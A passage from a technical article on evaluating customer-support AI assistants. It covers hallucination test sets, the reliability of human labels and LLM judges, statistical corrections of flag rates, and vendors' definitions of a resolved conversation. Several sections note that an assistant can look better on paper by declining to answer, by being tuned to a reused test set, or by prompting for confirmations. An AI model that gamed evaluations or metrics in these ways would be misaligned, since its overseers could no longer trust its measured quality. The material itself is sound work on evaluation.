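Shopify has moved from hand-picked test cases to samples of real conversations because its staff could not anticipate everything merchants would ask. This improves the estimate of typical quality but may leave few examples of rare but serious errors. Dropbox keeps a fixed set of selected queries and also continuously scores a sample of live traffic. Teams can copy failures from the random sample into the fixed tests, as Dropbox does, but adding known failures to the random sample would bias the estimated error rate.

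### Fin's 148 hallucinated answers

In 2025, Fin tested its generate-and-check loop on a hard set of 148 hallucinated answers. It gathered some from customer feedback and others by running its own checker over past answers. Static help content could in principle fully resolve every question in the set, so none required looking up an account.

The loop repaired 75% of the cases, sent 19% to a human and missed 6%. This is good evidence that it can fix many known errors, and the 148 cases are a useful regression set for later versions. But the study doesn't show how often Fin hallucinates in production, because every case was already a hallucination and the study doesn't report how many answers were searched to find them. The 6% is the share of known hallucinations that the loop missed, so it would be wrong to tell a customer that 6% of Fin's answers contain hallucinations. The set also contained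 no good answers, so the test couldn't measure how often the checker would block a correct reply or send it to a human unnecessarily.

A bigger weakness is that the checker both helped choose the cases and decided whether each new draft could go out. The cases it found are ones it can recognize, so the loop probably does better on them than on hallucinations in general. The cases from customer feedback are a fairer test, but Fin doesn't report them separately or explain how it verified the answers that the checker passed. In the password example, the corrected answer also said that a customer who receives no email might have a closed account. The post doesn't include the help article, so readers can't tell whether the article supports that statement.

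There was also no comparison with simply generating each answer again. Language models don't always repeat a mistake, so some of the 148 errors might have disappeared without feedback from the checker. Rerunning the same cases with the checker turned off would have shown how many.

### Human replies as an answer key

Support departments often have thousands of old replies from human staff, but these can be unreliable as correct answers for grading a bot. At T-Tech, about a quarter of the claims in operators' replies lacked full support in the material available to the bot. The exact share is uncertain because Stoianov and colleagues tuned Walker, the program that checked the claims, to raise false alarms rather than miss gaps. On 100 test examples, it found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of its flags were correct. The true share of supported claims was therefore probably somewhat higher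 than the measured 74.8%.

An operator's true reply can still be a bad reference answer if it relies on information the bot can't access. For example, an operator might check a payment system and write, "Your bonus will arrive on Thursday." A bot that hallucinated the same date without evidence would match this reply, while one that correctly explained that it couldn't see the date and offered to transfer the customer would not.

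T-Tech saw this effect when it trained the bot with a reward that combined support from the evidence with coverage of the operator's claims. When the reward counted all the operator's claims, a judge flagged 39.1% of the bot's text answers for hallucination. When it counted only verified claims, the rate fell to 32.5%. But the bot also addressed the customer's need less often, in 68.3% of cases instead of 72.6%, so some of the unverified material had been helping.

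A safer answer key lists the facts an answer must contain, with their sources, and the statements it must not make. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of 490 multi-turn conversations, uses required and forbidden elements, each written as a single testable claim. For the password question, the answer must say that the code comes by email and must not promise an SMS. Such a key also allows for different wordings, which comparison with one human reply handles badly. Anthropic suggests testing whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a case, and writing a passing answer to prove that the case is solvable.

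The operators' unsupported claims were still useful for finding gaps in the knowledge base. Editors took about five days to revise it, and developers spent about a week on new look-up tools. The share of supported items rose from 60.0% in a pilot to 75.9% after the revision, though the team also changed Walker's instructions in that period.

### Labelling and personal data

Reviewers should see the evidence the assistant had and the answer exactly as the customer saw it. T-Tech's quality reviewers worked from live internal records and judged the quality of the advice, so their labels didn't directly measure whether the bot's evidence supported its answer. Their labelling software also corrupted currency symbols, so in 139 of 1,025 answers, reviewers reported an error that wasn't in the original.

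Having several reviewers label each case helps reveal unclear instructions. Shopify has at least three product experts label each conversation and measures how often they agree. T-Tech used three reviewers and added up to two more when they disagreed. In its development data, 26–30% of the answers marked as errors had been flagged by only one reviewer. These answers wouldn't count as errors under a majority rule, so the team should write down how many flags it requires before labelling starts. The rule also has to state whether common knowledge that isn't in the sources counts as an error. Fin's checker, for example, flagged a draft reply for saying that financial advice usually costs money.

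Support conversations contain names, addresses and account details, which the team should remove before showing the conversations to reviewers or outside models. *CARGO* removed identifying details before labelling. T-Tech replaced names, contact details and customer numbers with invented ones before sending anything to an external model. Consistent substitutes work better than blanks because a reviewer can still check that the person named in the answer matches the one in the record. But masking can introduce errors. T-Tech found that name masking was one of the data faults that caused disagreements between its automatic judge and its reviewers, and had to fix its data preparation.

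Retention rules also affect which cases remain available. Nubank masks sensitive fields in its logs, restricts access and deletes records on a schedule. Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than ordinary ones, so *Who's in Charge?* used the rated ones to study trends over time. A company with similar rules could end up with mostly rated conversations in its archive. It can avoid this by labelling the random sample promptly and keeping the labels after deleting the text. *Beyond the Final Prompt* keeps measurements and scrambled case numbers but no text, so auditors can check the results without reading anyone's messages.

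### Splitting and refreshing the set

Developers need some cases to study and others they haven't seen to test on. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank split 8,000 real conversations in half, using one half to set up its simulated customers and the other to check them. A random split can leak information, since one customer may write three times about the same lost card. Keeping each customer's conversations in the same part avoids this, and near-copies from different customers should also stay together.

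Even without reading the test cases, a team can tune its assistant to them by trying many versions and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions all have a true hallucination rate of 10%, and the team tests each on 500 cases. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 7.5% by luck. The sign of this problem is a score that keeps improving on the old set but not on new cases. Stoianov and colleagues warn that reusing their test set may have made its results look too good, so they tested the final version on a fresh sample from two weeks later, excluding customers in the earlier data. Its hallucination rate was 7.1%, compared with 8.6% on the original set, so there was no sign of tuning to those cases.

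Labels also go out of date when documents change. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an old test will fail a correct answer or pass an outdated one. A typical sign is that a group of tests starts failing on the day someone edits an article, even though the assistant hasn't changed. An edit can also make an unsupported claim supported, as when T-Tech's editor added the missing 96-hour rule. If each case records its document versions, the team can find every case that depends on an edited article and relabel it.

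The random sample needs replacing regularly because customers' questions also change. If the hallucination rate rises from one month's sample to the next, either the assistant has got worse or the questions have got harder. Running the current assistant on last month's cases, with the documents saved at the time, helps to show which.

### Old conversations and simulated customers

Stored conversations are also limited because the customer was talking to a different bot. Suppose the old bot listed two cards and asked which one was lost, and the customer wrote "the second one". If the new bot never shows the list, that reply makes no sense. A replayed conversation isn't a fair test of the new bot once the customer is answering questions it didn't ask.

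*TurnFlow* measured the effect in scenarios where one model passed and another failed when each talked to a simulated user who reacted to its replies. Giving the failing model the user messages from the successful model's conversation turned 45.8% of the failures into passes. Giving it the whole earlier conversation, including the successful model's replies, turned 62.5% into passes. In the opposite direction, user messages from the failing model's conversation turned 54.2% of passes into failures, and the whole earlier conversation turned 60.4% into failures. Reusing a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict in at most 3.6% of cases. These rates apply only to scenarios on which the two models had disagreed, so the effect across all conversations would be smaller.

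Average scores can hide this problem. On one set of 200 tests, the pass rate was 35.0% with replayed messages and 36.5% with a user who reacted to the replies. T-Tech avoids part of the problem by grading only the next reply, but the earlier turns still come from the old bot or an operator. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how assistants use tools, warns that a history of ideal replies can inflate scores on later turns because the model picks up the pattern.

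The alternative is a language model that plays the customer and reacts to the new bot. Shopify extracts the merchant's goal from a real conversation and has a simulated merchant pursue it with each candidate version. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* (2026) describes a similar tool for Fin's business customers. Each test specifies the customer's opening message and later disclosures, the data Fin can access, and the criteria for passing. Teams can generate tests from real conversations, rerun them after any change, and turn a live conversation that Fin handled poorly into a new test.

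Simulated customers tend to be too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages when it played a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of real people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

The model that plays the customer also affects test results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations underestimated performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. *TurnFlow*, which controls what the simulated user reveals at each turn, found a difference of at most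 4% between models. Tighter scripts may make simulations more stable, though the two studies used different tasks.

Nubank checked how closely its simulated customers resembled real ones before relying on them. For each of four past versions of its card-delivery assistant, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones on message length, number of turns, overall meaning (using vectors) and scores from LLM judges. For the latest version, seven experts also read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations and tried to tell them apart. The researchers describe the similarity as moderate. They consider this enough to find large differences between versions, and they use live experiments for smaller or ambiguous ones.

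## Scoring answers and estimating the hallucination rate

Once a team has stored answers with their evidence, people usually label a few hundred of them for hallucinations, and a language model scores the rest. Both make mistakes, so the share of answers either one flags can be far from the share that contain hallucinations.

### Labelling by hand

Reviewers need written rules because unsupported statements are easy to miss. Zimmerman and colleagues give an invented example in which a bank's customer asks for a car loan. According to the retrieved article, the bank offers home, car and personal loans, and a typical 30-year mortgage rate is 5.5%. The assistant replies that car loans start at 5.5%. Car loans and the 5.5% figure both appear in the article, but it doesn't connect them, so the reply is unsupported.

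The rules can also separate statements that contradict the evidence from statements that the evidence doesn't mention. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a public test set from Amazon. The two may need different fixes, because a contradiction suggests that the model misread a passage, while an unmentioned fact may mean that a document is missing.

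Several labels per example are more reliable than a single pass by one person. Amazon collected up to six. Gupta and colleagues report that at Nubank, three operations analysts labelled each case and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority label became the reference. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers re-examined the human labels in two public datasets of summaries, alongside verdicts from two language models. When a model gave its reasons and quoted the relevant text, the reviewers often sided with it over the original label. Some of them may simply have found the model's argument persuasive, so it is safer for people to label before seeing the model's verdict.

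Two reviewers who flag few answers will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers label 100 answers:

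| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **First reviewer passes** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each flags 10% of the answers, so by chance they would both flag 0.10 × 0.10 of them and both pass 0.90 × 0.90, which makes *p*ₑ 0.82. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If each reviewer had flagged half the answers, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

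Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone. Wang and colleagues report 92% raw agreement among LinkedIn's three reviewers, which could be moderate or very good depending on how often they used each label. Zimmerman and colleagues report an average of 0.79 across four companies for Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high.

Kappa, by contrast, can be low when hallucinations are rare, even if reviewers agree on nearly every answer. If two reviewers each flag two answers in 100 and have one of them in common, they agree on 98% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.49. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected measures. It is better still to publish how many answers were flagged by both reviewers, only the first, only the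 second, and neither, since readers can calculate either measure from those four counts.

### How an LLM judge scores an answer

An LLM judge follows written rules, much as a reviewer does. The prompt in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) gives the judge a question, the retrieved documents and the reply. The judge splits the reply into short factual claims and labels each one "supported", "contradicted", "unsupported" or "ambiguous". It also quotes up to two pieces of evidence with their document numbers, so that a reviewer can check the verdict quickly.

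If the assistant in the password example promises a six-digit code by SMS within five minutes, the judge should label the six digits "supported", the SMS "contradicted" and the five minutes "unsupported". The last two are hallucinations.

The next step is to decide how serious each unsupported claim is. Fin's checker grades each problem as low or high, but the finance prompt doesn't include this step. The team then has to combine the results for individual claims into a verdict on the whole reply. The finance prompt converts the share of supported claims into a score from 1 to 5, and any share above 90% earns a 5, so a reply with 19 supported claims and one invented refund deadline gets full marks. A support team would do better to fail any reply with a serious unsupported claim, as Fin does.

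The judge's instructions also need to define what counts as evidence. T-Tech gives its judge the conversation, the business rules and the results of the agent's look-ups, but the judge should use the conversation only to clarify the request. If a customer writes that a friend received a bonus of 5,000 roubles, the assistant can't cite that as the official amount. Stoianov and colleagues found during development that their judge was treating the conversation as evidence and changed its instructions.

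Zimmerman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged much more accurately when it received one sentence at a time. Every detector they tested made more mistakes as the input got longer. Newer models probably handle long inputs better, but a team can easily check by running the same comparison on its own labels.

Those labels should cover hallucinations that an assistant actually produced. Chen and colleagues report that a trained detector scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a language model had written hallucinations on request, but only 0.66–0.69 on two sets of natural hallucinations. They also found that a plain LLM judge was competitive with specialized detectors on retrieval-grounded answers, though all the methods left a lot of room for improvement.

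### Consistent judges can still be biased

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 62%, yet both were highly consistent across repeated tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. This bias doesn't affect a judge that checks one answer against documents, but a team comparing two versions side by side should show them in both orders.

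Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges and found almost no link between answer length and verdict in any of them, although judges are often said to prefer longer answers. The study used only one set of instructions. It also found that a model that judges well on one task may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and 20th on one of objective correctness.

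A judge may also favour text from its own model family. T-Tech had reason to worry about this, since GPT-5.5 was its judge and one candidate had learned from GPT-5.5's answers. The company rescored that candidate and the version it later deployed with three other judges:

| Judge | Deployed version | Candidate trained on GPT-5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
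| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7% | 5.2% |

All four judges flagged the deployed version less often, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but the hallucination rate does. For the same answers, the rate was 9.5% under one judge and 1.5% under another, even though all four had the same prompt and evidence. A published rate therefore means little without the judge's name and measured error rates, and a team that changes judges has to rescore its old versions before comparing them with new ones.

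### Nubank's judge study

Gupta and colleagues built judges for Nubank's card-delivery assistant. Each judge answered one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant had failed to reissue a card. The five label sets had 888, 816, 246, 90 and 90 cases. Nubank used 40% of each set to improve the judge's prompt, 30% to choose between versions and 30% for the final test.

The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, starting from a short handwritten prompt. GPT-5.1 studied its errors and the analysts' explanations, then proposed changes. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the analysts' majority label, rose on all four of these sets:

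| Question for the judge | Labelled cases | Accuracy from always choosing the commoner label | Starter prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failure | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Nubank also measured how closely seven models agreed when given the same prompt on the card-reissue question. With the starter prompt, most pairs agreed little more than chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of zero because the smaller model gave every case the same label. This seems inconsistent with the 77.8% accuracy in the table, since a judge that always gave one label would score about 51%. The two analyses may have used different prompts or cases.

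With the optimized prompt, kappa rose to 0.745 for that pair and to 0.95 for GPT-5 and o3. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the judging no longer depended much on the model. But judges can agree and still be wrong if they all misread a rule in the same way. On this question, GPT-4.1-mini still contradicted the analysts in 18% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 may have been more accurate, but their agreement with each other isn't evidence enough to establish that. All seven models came from OpenAI, so they may share errors that another company's model wouldn't make.

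The second lesson is that a small test set leaves a judge's accuracy uncertain. The test portion of a 90-case set has about 27 cases. On the question about customer input, always choosing the more common label gets 21 of them right (77.8%), and the optimized judge got 24 right (88.9%), three more. Nubank reports a margin of error of zero for the 88.9%, but only because the score was identical in five runs on the same cases. If the 27 cases are treated as a sample, the 95% interval is about 72–96%, which includes the 77.8% from always choosing the more common label.

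Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Only about six of the 27 cases had the rarer label, so a judge that missed all six but labeled the rest correctly would still score 77.8%. A team needs to know how many of the rarer cases the judge catches, and it may need to label more of them to measure this.

### Separate scores work better than one

LinkedIn's judge rates an answer on several qualities, including groundedness (whether the retrieved articles support it), relevance and completeness. Wang and colleagues removed these scores one at a time and compared the results with human labels on 100 support chats. The reviewers didn't know which system had produced each answer.

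| Scores available | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| All | 87% |
| Without completeness | 86% |
| Without content relevance | 82% |
| Without groundedness | 76% |
| One overall score only | 67% |

A single overall score probably did worst because a fluent, relevant answer can score well despite one invented fact. With 100 chats, the one-point drop for completeness could easily be chance, but the drops of 11 and 20 points are less likely to be. The 87% is raw agreement, so it has the same weakness as the figures for human reviewers above. It also doesn't separate missed hallucinations from false flags, and a team needs to know how often each occurs to estimate its hallucination rate.

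### Correcting the flag rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of supported answers that it passes. The answers it flags are a mixture of true and false alarms:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

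*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers rather than the hallucination rate, so their sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa.

Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated true rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. For 10,000 answers, this works out as follows:

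| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 312 | 78 | 390 |
| **Supported answer** | 288 | 9,322 | 9,610 |
| **Total** | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 97% of supported answers, but these so outnumber the unsupported ones that nearly half the flags are false. A team that reported the 6% as its hallucination rate would overstate the true rate by half.

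The corrected figure is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an interval that takes this into account. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

√[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ ] / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *f* is the flagged share of *n* answers, *t* is the corrected rate, *a* is sensitivity and *b* is specificity. The human labels cover *m*₀ supported answers and *m*₁ hallucinated ones. With 10,000 scored answers, and labels for 200 supported and 100 hallucinated ones, the 95% interval around a corrected rate of 3.9% is about 0.9–6.9%. Labelling 1,000 supported answers instead of 200 narrows it to about 2.4–5.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more hallucinated answers would barely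 narrow the interval.

A team that can collect 1,000 human labels could instead label 1,000 random answers and count the hallucinations. At this rate, that would give a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, compared with ±1.5 points for the correction formula with the same number of labels and unlimited judge scores. Lee and colleagues show that the correction's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%, and hallucination rates are usually much lower.

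A better option is to combine the two sources, using a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate in the sample)

The weight *λ* depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels. Suppose reviewers find hallucinations in 4.5% of a random sample, and the judge flags 7% of that sample but only 6% of all answers. The sample probably has slightly more hallucinations than average, so setting *λ* to 0.5 lowers the estimate to 4.0%. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error for this judge is about ±0.9 points. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two methods and found the combined one more efficient.

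### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is hardly better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as a minimum condition that the judge must flag hallucinated answers more often than supported ones. If the judge flags them only slightly more often, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies errors in the flag rate. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, for instance, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

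The formula also fails when the judge's error rates on the labelled answers don't apply to the new ones, as with T-Tech's published figures. The company compared its judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers. The judge flagged 74% of the answers that at least one reviewer had marked as wrong, and 83% of its flags were correct. Together with the 291 disagreements, these figures imply a specificity of only about 66%, meaning the judge wrongly flagged about a third of good answers. But it flagged just 8.6% of all the deployed assistant's answers, so the formula gives a negative hallucination rate, which is impossible.

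This is partly because the reviewers and the judge counted different things as hallucinations. Stoianov and colleagues checked all 291 disagreements by hand. In 70 cases, the reviewers had marked currency symbols that the labelling software had corrupted, and in 40 they had overlooked missing information that the judge caught. Another 67 were unsupported additions that the reviewers considered harmless. In 103, the judge had missed a real error. Correcting the first two groups raised kappa from 0.378 to 0.619 and the implied specificity to about 81%, but the formula still gives a negative hallucination rate, so the judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of the deployed assistant's answers than of the labelled ones. A team in this position needs to label a random sample of its current assistant's answers, using the judge's definition of hallucination.

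Comparing two versions is even riskier, because the judge may be worse at spotting one version's errors. Fiedler tested this on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, both correct and incorrect. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

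Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model before trusting a comparison, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. A support team would therefore need to label some answers from both the old and new versions, because a judge trained on short replies may miss more hallucinations in a version that writes longer ones.

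### What zero failures can prove

LinkedIn tested its full assistant and three simpler set-ups on 100 past support interactions, running each interaction several times. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles didn't support. The simpler set-ups had hallucination rates of 4.8–6.2%, compared with under 0.1% for the full assistant.

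The number of cases limits what we can conclude from such a low rate. If the true hallucination rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

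If 100 independent interactions produce no hallucinations, the upper bound on the hallucination rate is about 3%. To support a claim of under 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 interactions with no hallucinations. Repeating the same interactions can't replace collecting new ones. If LinkedIn ran each of its 100 interactions ten times, it would have 1,000 answers, but still to only 100 questions. The repeats would show whether the assistant handles those questions reliably, but would provide little evidence about questions outside the set.

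Judge errors raise the bound further. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss one hallucination in five, so zero flags in 100 interactions would leave an upper bound of nearly 4%. The full assistant probably did hallucinate less than the three simpler versions, since they all had rates around 5% on the same interactions. But the evidence fits a true rate of 1% or 2% on new questions as well as it fits one below 0.1%.

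### Why the answer rate matters

An assistant can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know without any documents, shows how large this effect can be. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in only 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, because it declined 31% of the questions and Gemma declined less than 3%.

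Retrieval-grounded products differ in the same way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three and found that 97–98% of the answers each one gave were correct. Their rates of declining ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. Per 1,000 questions, the results work out roughly as follows:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 948 | 19 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 867 | 22 | 111 |
| Gemini | 968 | 30 | 2 |

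Gemini gave about 20 more correct answers than OpenAI's system and 11 more wrong ones. If declining to answer scores zero, Gemini is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about twice the credit for a correct one. A penalty that low may suit questions about opening hours, but probably not questions about loan repayments. CustomGPT.ai declined most often but still gave slightly more wrong answers than OpenAI's system.

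Some refusals are correct, so a team should score answerable and unanswerable questions separately. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports how often a system attempts questions that have an answer and how often it declines those that don't. Across 40 configurations, adding a single search raised the average attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3% and the average correct-refusal rate from 17.1% to 56.4%. Better evidence can therefore improve both rates. Letting the systems search repeatedly raised the attempt rate slightly, to 97.9%, but cut the correct-refusal rate to 46.4%.

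The share of answers that fully addressed the question rose from 78.7% in LinkedIn's basic set-up to 87.8% in its full assistant, so the results don't suggest that the assistant achieved its low hallucination rate by saying less.

The answer rate also affects how big an improvement looks. T-Tech's deployed version hallucinated in 8.6% of its text answers, compared with 13.6% for the candidate trained on GPT-5.5's answers. But the deployed version gave a text answer in 88.9% of conversations, while the candidate did so in only 60.2%. As a share of all conversations, the hallucination rates are much closer, at 7.6% and 8.2%, because the deployed version answered more often.

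## Deciding what counts as a resolved conversation

A hallucination rate describes an assistant's answers but doesn't show whether they helped. To measure that, a company also has to decide which conversations count as resolved, and many customers leave without saying whether their problem was solved. How the company counts those conversations can change the reported resolution rate by many percentage points, even if the assistant stays the same.

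### Five conversations

A hard resolution requires the customer's confirmation, such as "That helped", while a soft resolution requires only an answer and no further request for help. An escalation is a transfer to a human agent, whether the customer or the assistant chose it. A deflection is any conversation that ends without reaching a human, and the share of conversations that end this way is called the automation rate or, by some vendors, the containment rate. According to Ada's *Resolution rate optimization*, a guide from another maker of support assistants, this rate counts a customer who got frustrated and gave up the same as a satisfied one.

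| Conversation | Hard resolution | Soft resolution | Deflection | Escalation | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer follows the password steps and writes "That worked, thanks." | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A customer gets the steps for changing an address, follows them and never replies. | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A customer asks for a refund, gets a link to the refund policy, leaves and phones the company the next day. | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
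| A customer writes "Hi", gets a greeting and leaves. | No | No | Yes | No | No request made |
| A customer reports a stolen card. The assistant freezes it and passes the customer to a human for a replacement. | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

For these five conversations, the automation rate is 80%, the hard resolution rate is 20%, and the combined hard and soft resolution rate is 60%. The assistant fully solved two of the five problems, or 40%. The stolen-card conversation lowers every rate except the escalation rate, although freezing the card immediately may have been the most useful thing the assistant did.

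### How three vendors count

A company that buys an assistant usually also gets the vendor's definition of a resolved conversation. Intercom, now called Fin, used the terms "hard" and "soft" resolution on an older help page. Its current page uses "confirmed" and "assumed" for the same two things.

On 18 May 2026, Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, introduced three tiers for classifying conversations. An "assisted escalation" is a conversation that a human finished. For the rest, Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model check whether the assistant satisfactorily resolved the request. A conversation that passes is a "verified resolution", and one that fails is a "contained resolution". HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, updated in August 2026, describes only one kind of resolution, which doesn't require the customer to confirm anything.

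| | Fin | Zendesk | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting period** | 24 hours after the last answer | 72 hours without a follow-up | 72 hours after the customer's last message |
| **Not a resolution** | Greetings, clarifying questions that the customer never answers, requests for more help | Small talk, requests for more help, transfers to a human | Replies that neither share a source nor perform an action, transfers that the customer triggers |
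| **Customer returns** | Asking for more help in the same conversation cancels the resolution and the charge, even in a later billing period | A request for more help within 72 hours prevents a resolution | The status stays fixed after 72 hours, and a later email can lead to a second resolution and charge |
| **What the buyer pays for** | Confirmed and assumed resolutions, and procedures that the buyer designed to end in a handoff, at $0.99 each | Verified resolutions only | Resolutions, including sales leads that the assistant assesses |

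HubSpot's page doesn't give a price in dollars. My AskAI's *HubSpot Breeze AI Pricing Explained*, a competitor's blog post, reports a price of $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 2026. HubSpot previously charged $1.00 for every conversation, resolved or not.

A longer waiting period catches more customers who come back, but it delays the results. HubSpot warns that its figures for the current week always lag. Even 72 hours is too short for some problems. A customer told that a refund will arrive in five working days can't tell in that time whether the answer was right.

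Resolution counts can also miss customers who return through another channel. Fin's rule covers people who come back to the same conversation. Zendesk's rules from before the new tiers, set out in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, counted one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. So if a customer doesn't get help in chat and then phones, the chat may still count as a resolution. To spot this, a company has to link its chat, email and phone records by customer.

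Fin and HubSpot can both count a conversation as resolved after an employee steps in. If an employee corrects a wrong answer before the customer complains, Fin still bills for the conversation. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom customer posting as bosbeest objected that staff only join a chat to solve the customer's issue. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told an event audience that a colleague's reply would cancel the charge. Intercom cancels it only if the customer asks for more help. HubSpot likewise ignores transfers that a company's own staff start.

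Definitions also change. Zendesk's reported resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions, but since May 2026 it has included contained ones too. Suppose 10,000 conversations consist of 4,500 verified resolutions, 1,500 contained ones, 3,000 escalations and 1,000 exchanges of small talk. The old formula gives 45% and the new one 60%. Zendesk's own model did not confirm the 1,500 extra conversations as solved, though Zendesk doesn't charge for them. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) told customers that their rate might increase. Zendesk also reclassified up to two years of past conversations, so its dashboard is consistent over time but no longer matches reports that customers saved earlier.

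Ada began changing its assessment on 10 November 2026 and told customers that their rates might go up or down, even though their assistants would behave as before. Past conversations keep their old labels, so a customer's graph may jump on the day of the change.

### Why neither count is the truth

Pedro Tabacof, a principal machine learning scientist at Fin, told the podcast The Experimentation Edge in 2026 that nobody can measure real resolution exactly, because a customer who leaves without feedback may or may not have got help. Fin therefore uses proxies. It doesn't count a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after negative feedback, and it excludes "hi, bye" exchanges in which the assistant provided nothing.

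These exclusions remove obvious failures but miss customers who give up without saying so. Fin's help page says that when a customer is frustrated with an answer and just leaves, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution, at the usual $0.99. If Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a human, there is no charge.

Counting only hard resolutions avoids this problem but misses everyone who got help and closed the window. Customers who reply are also unlikely to be typical. Someone resetting a password knows within a minute whether it worked, while someone waiting for a refund has nothing to confirm yet. An assistant that ends every answer with "Did that help?" will probably collect more confirmations without solving more problems. Some customers will also confirm a wrong answer before they discover the error.

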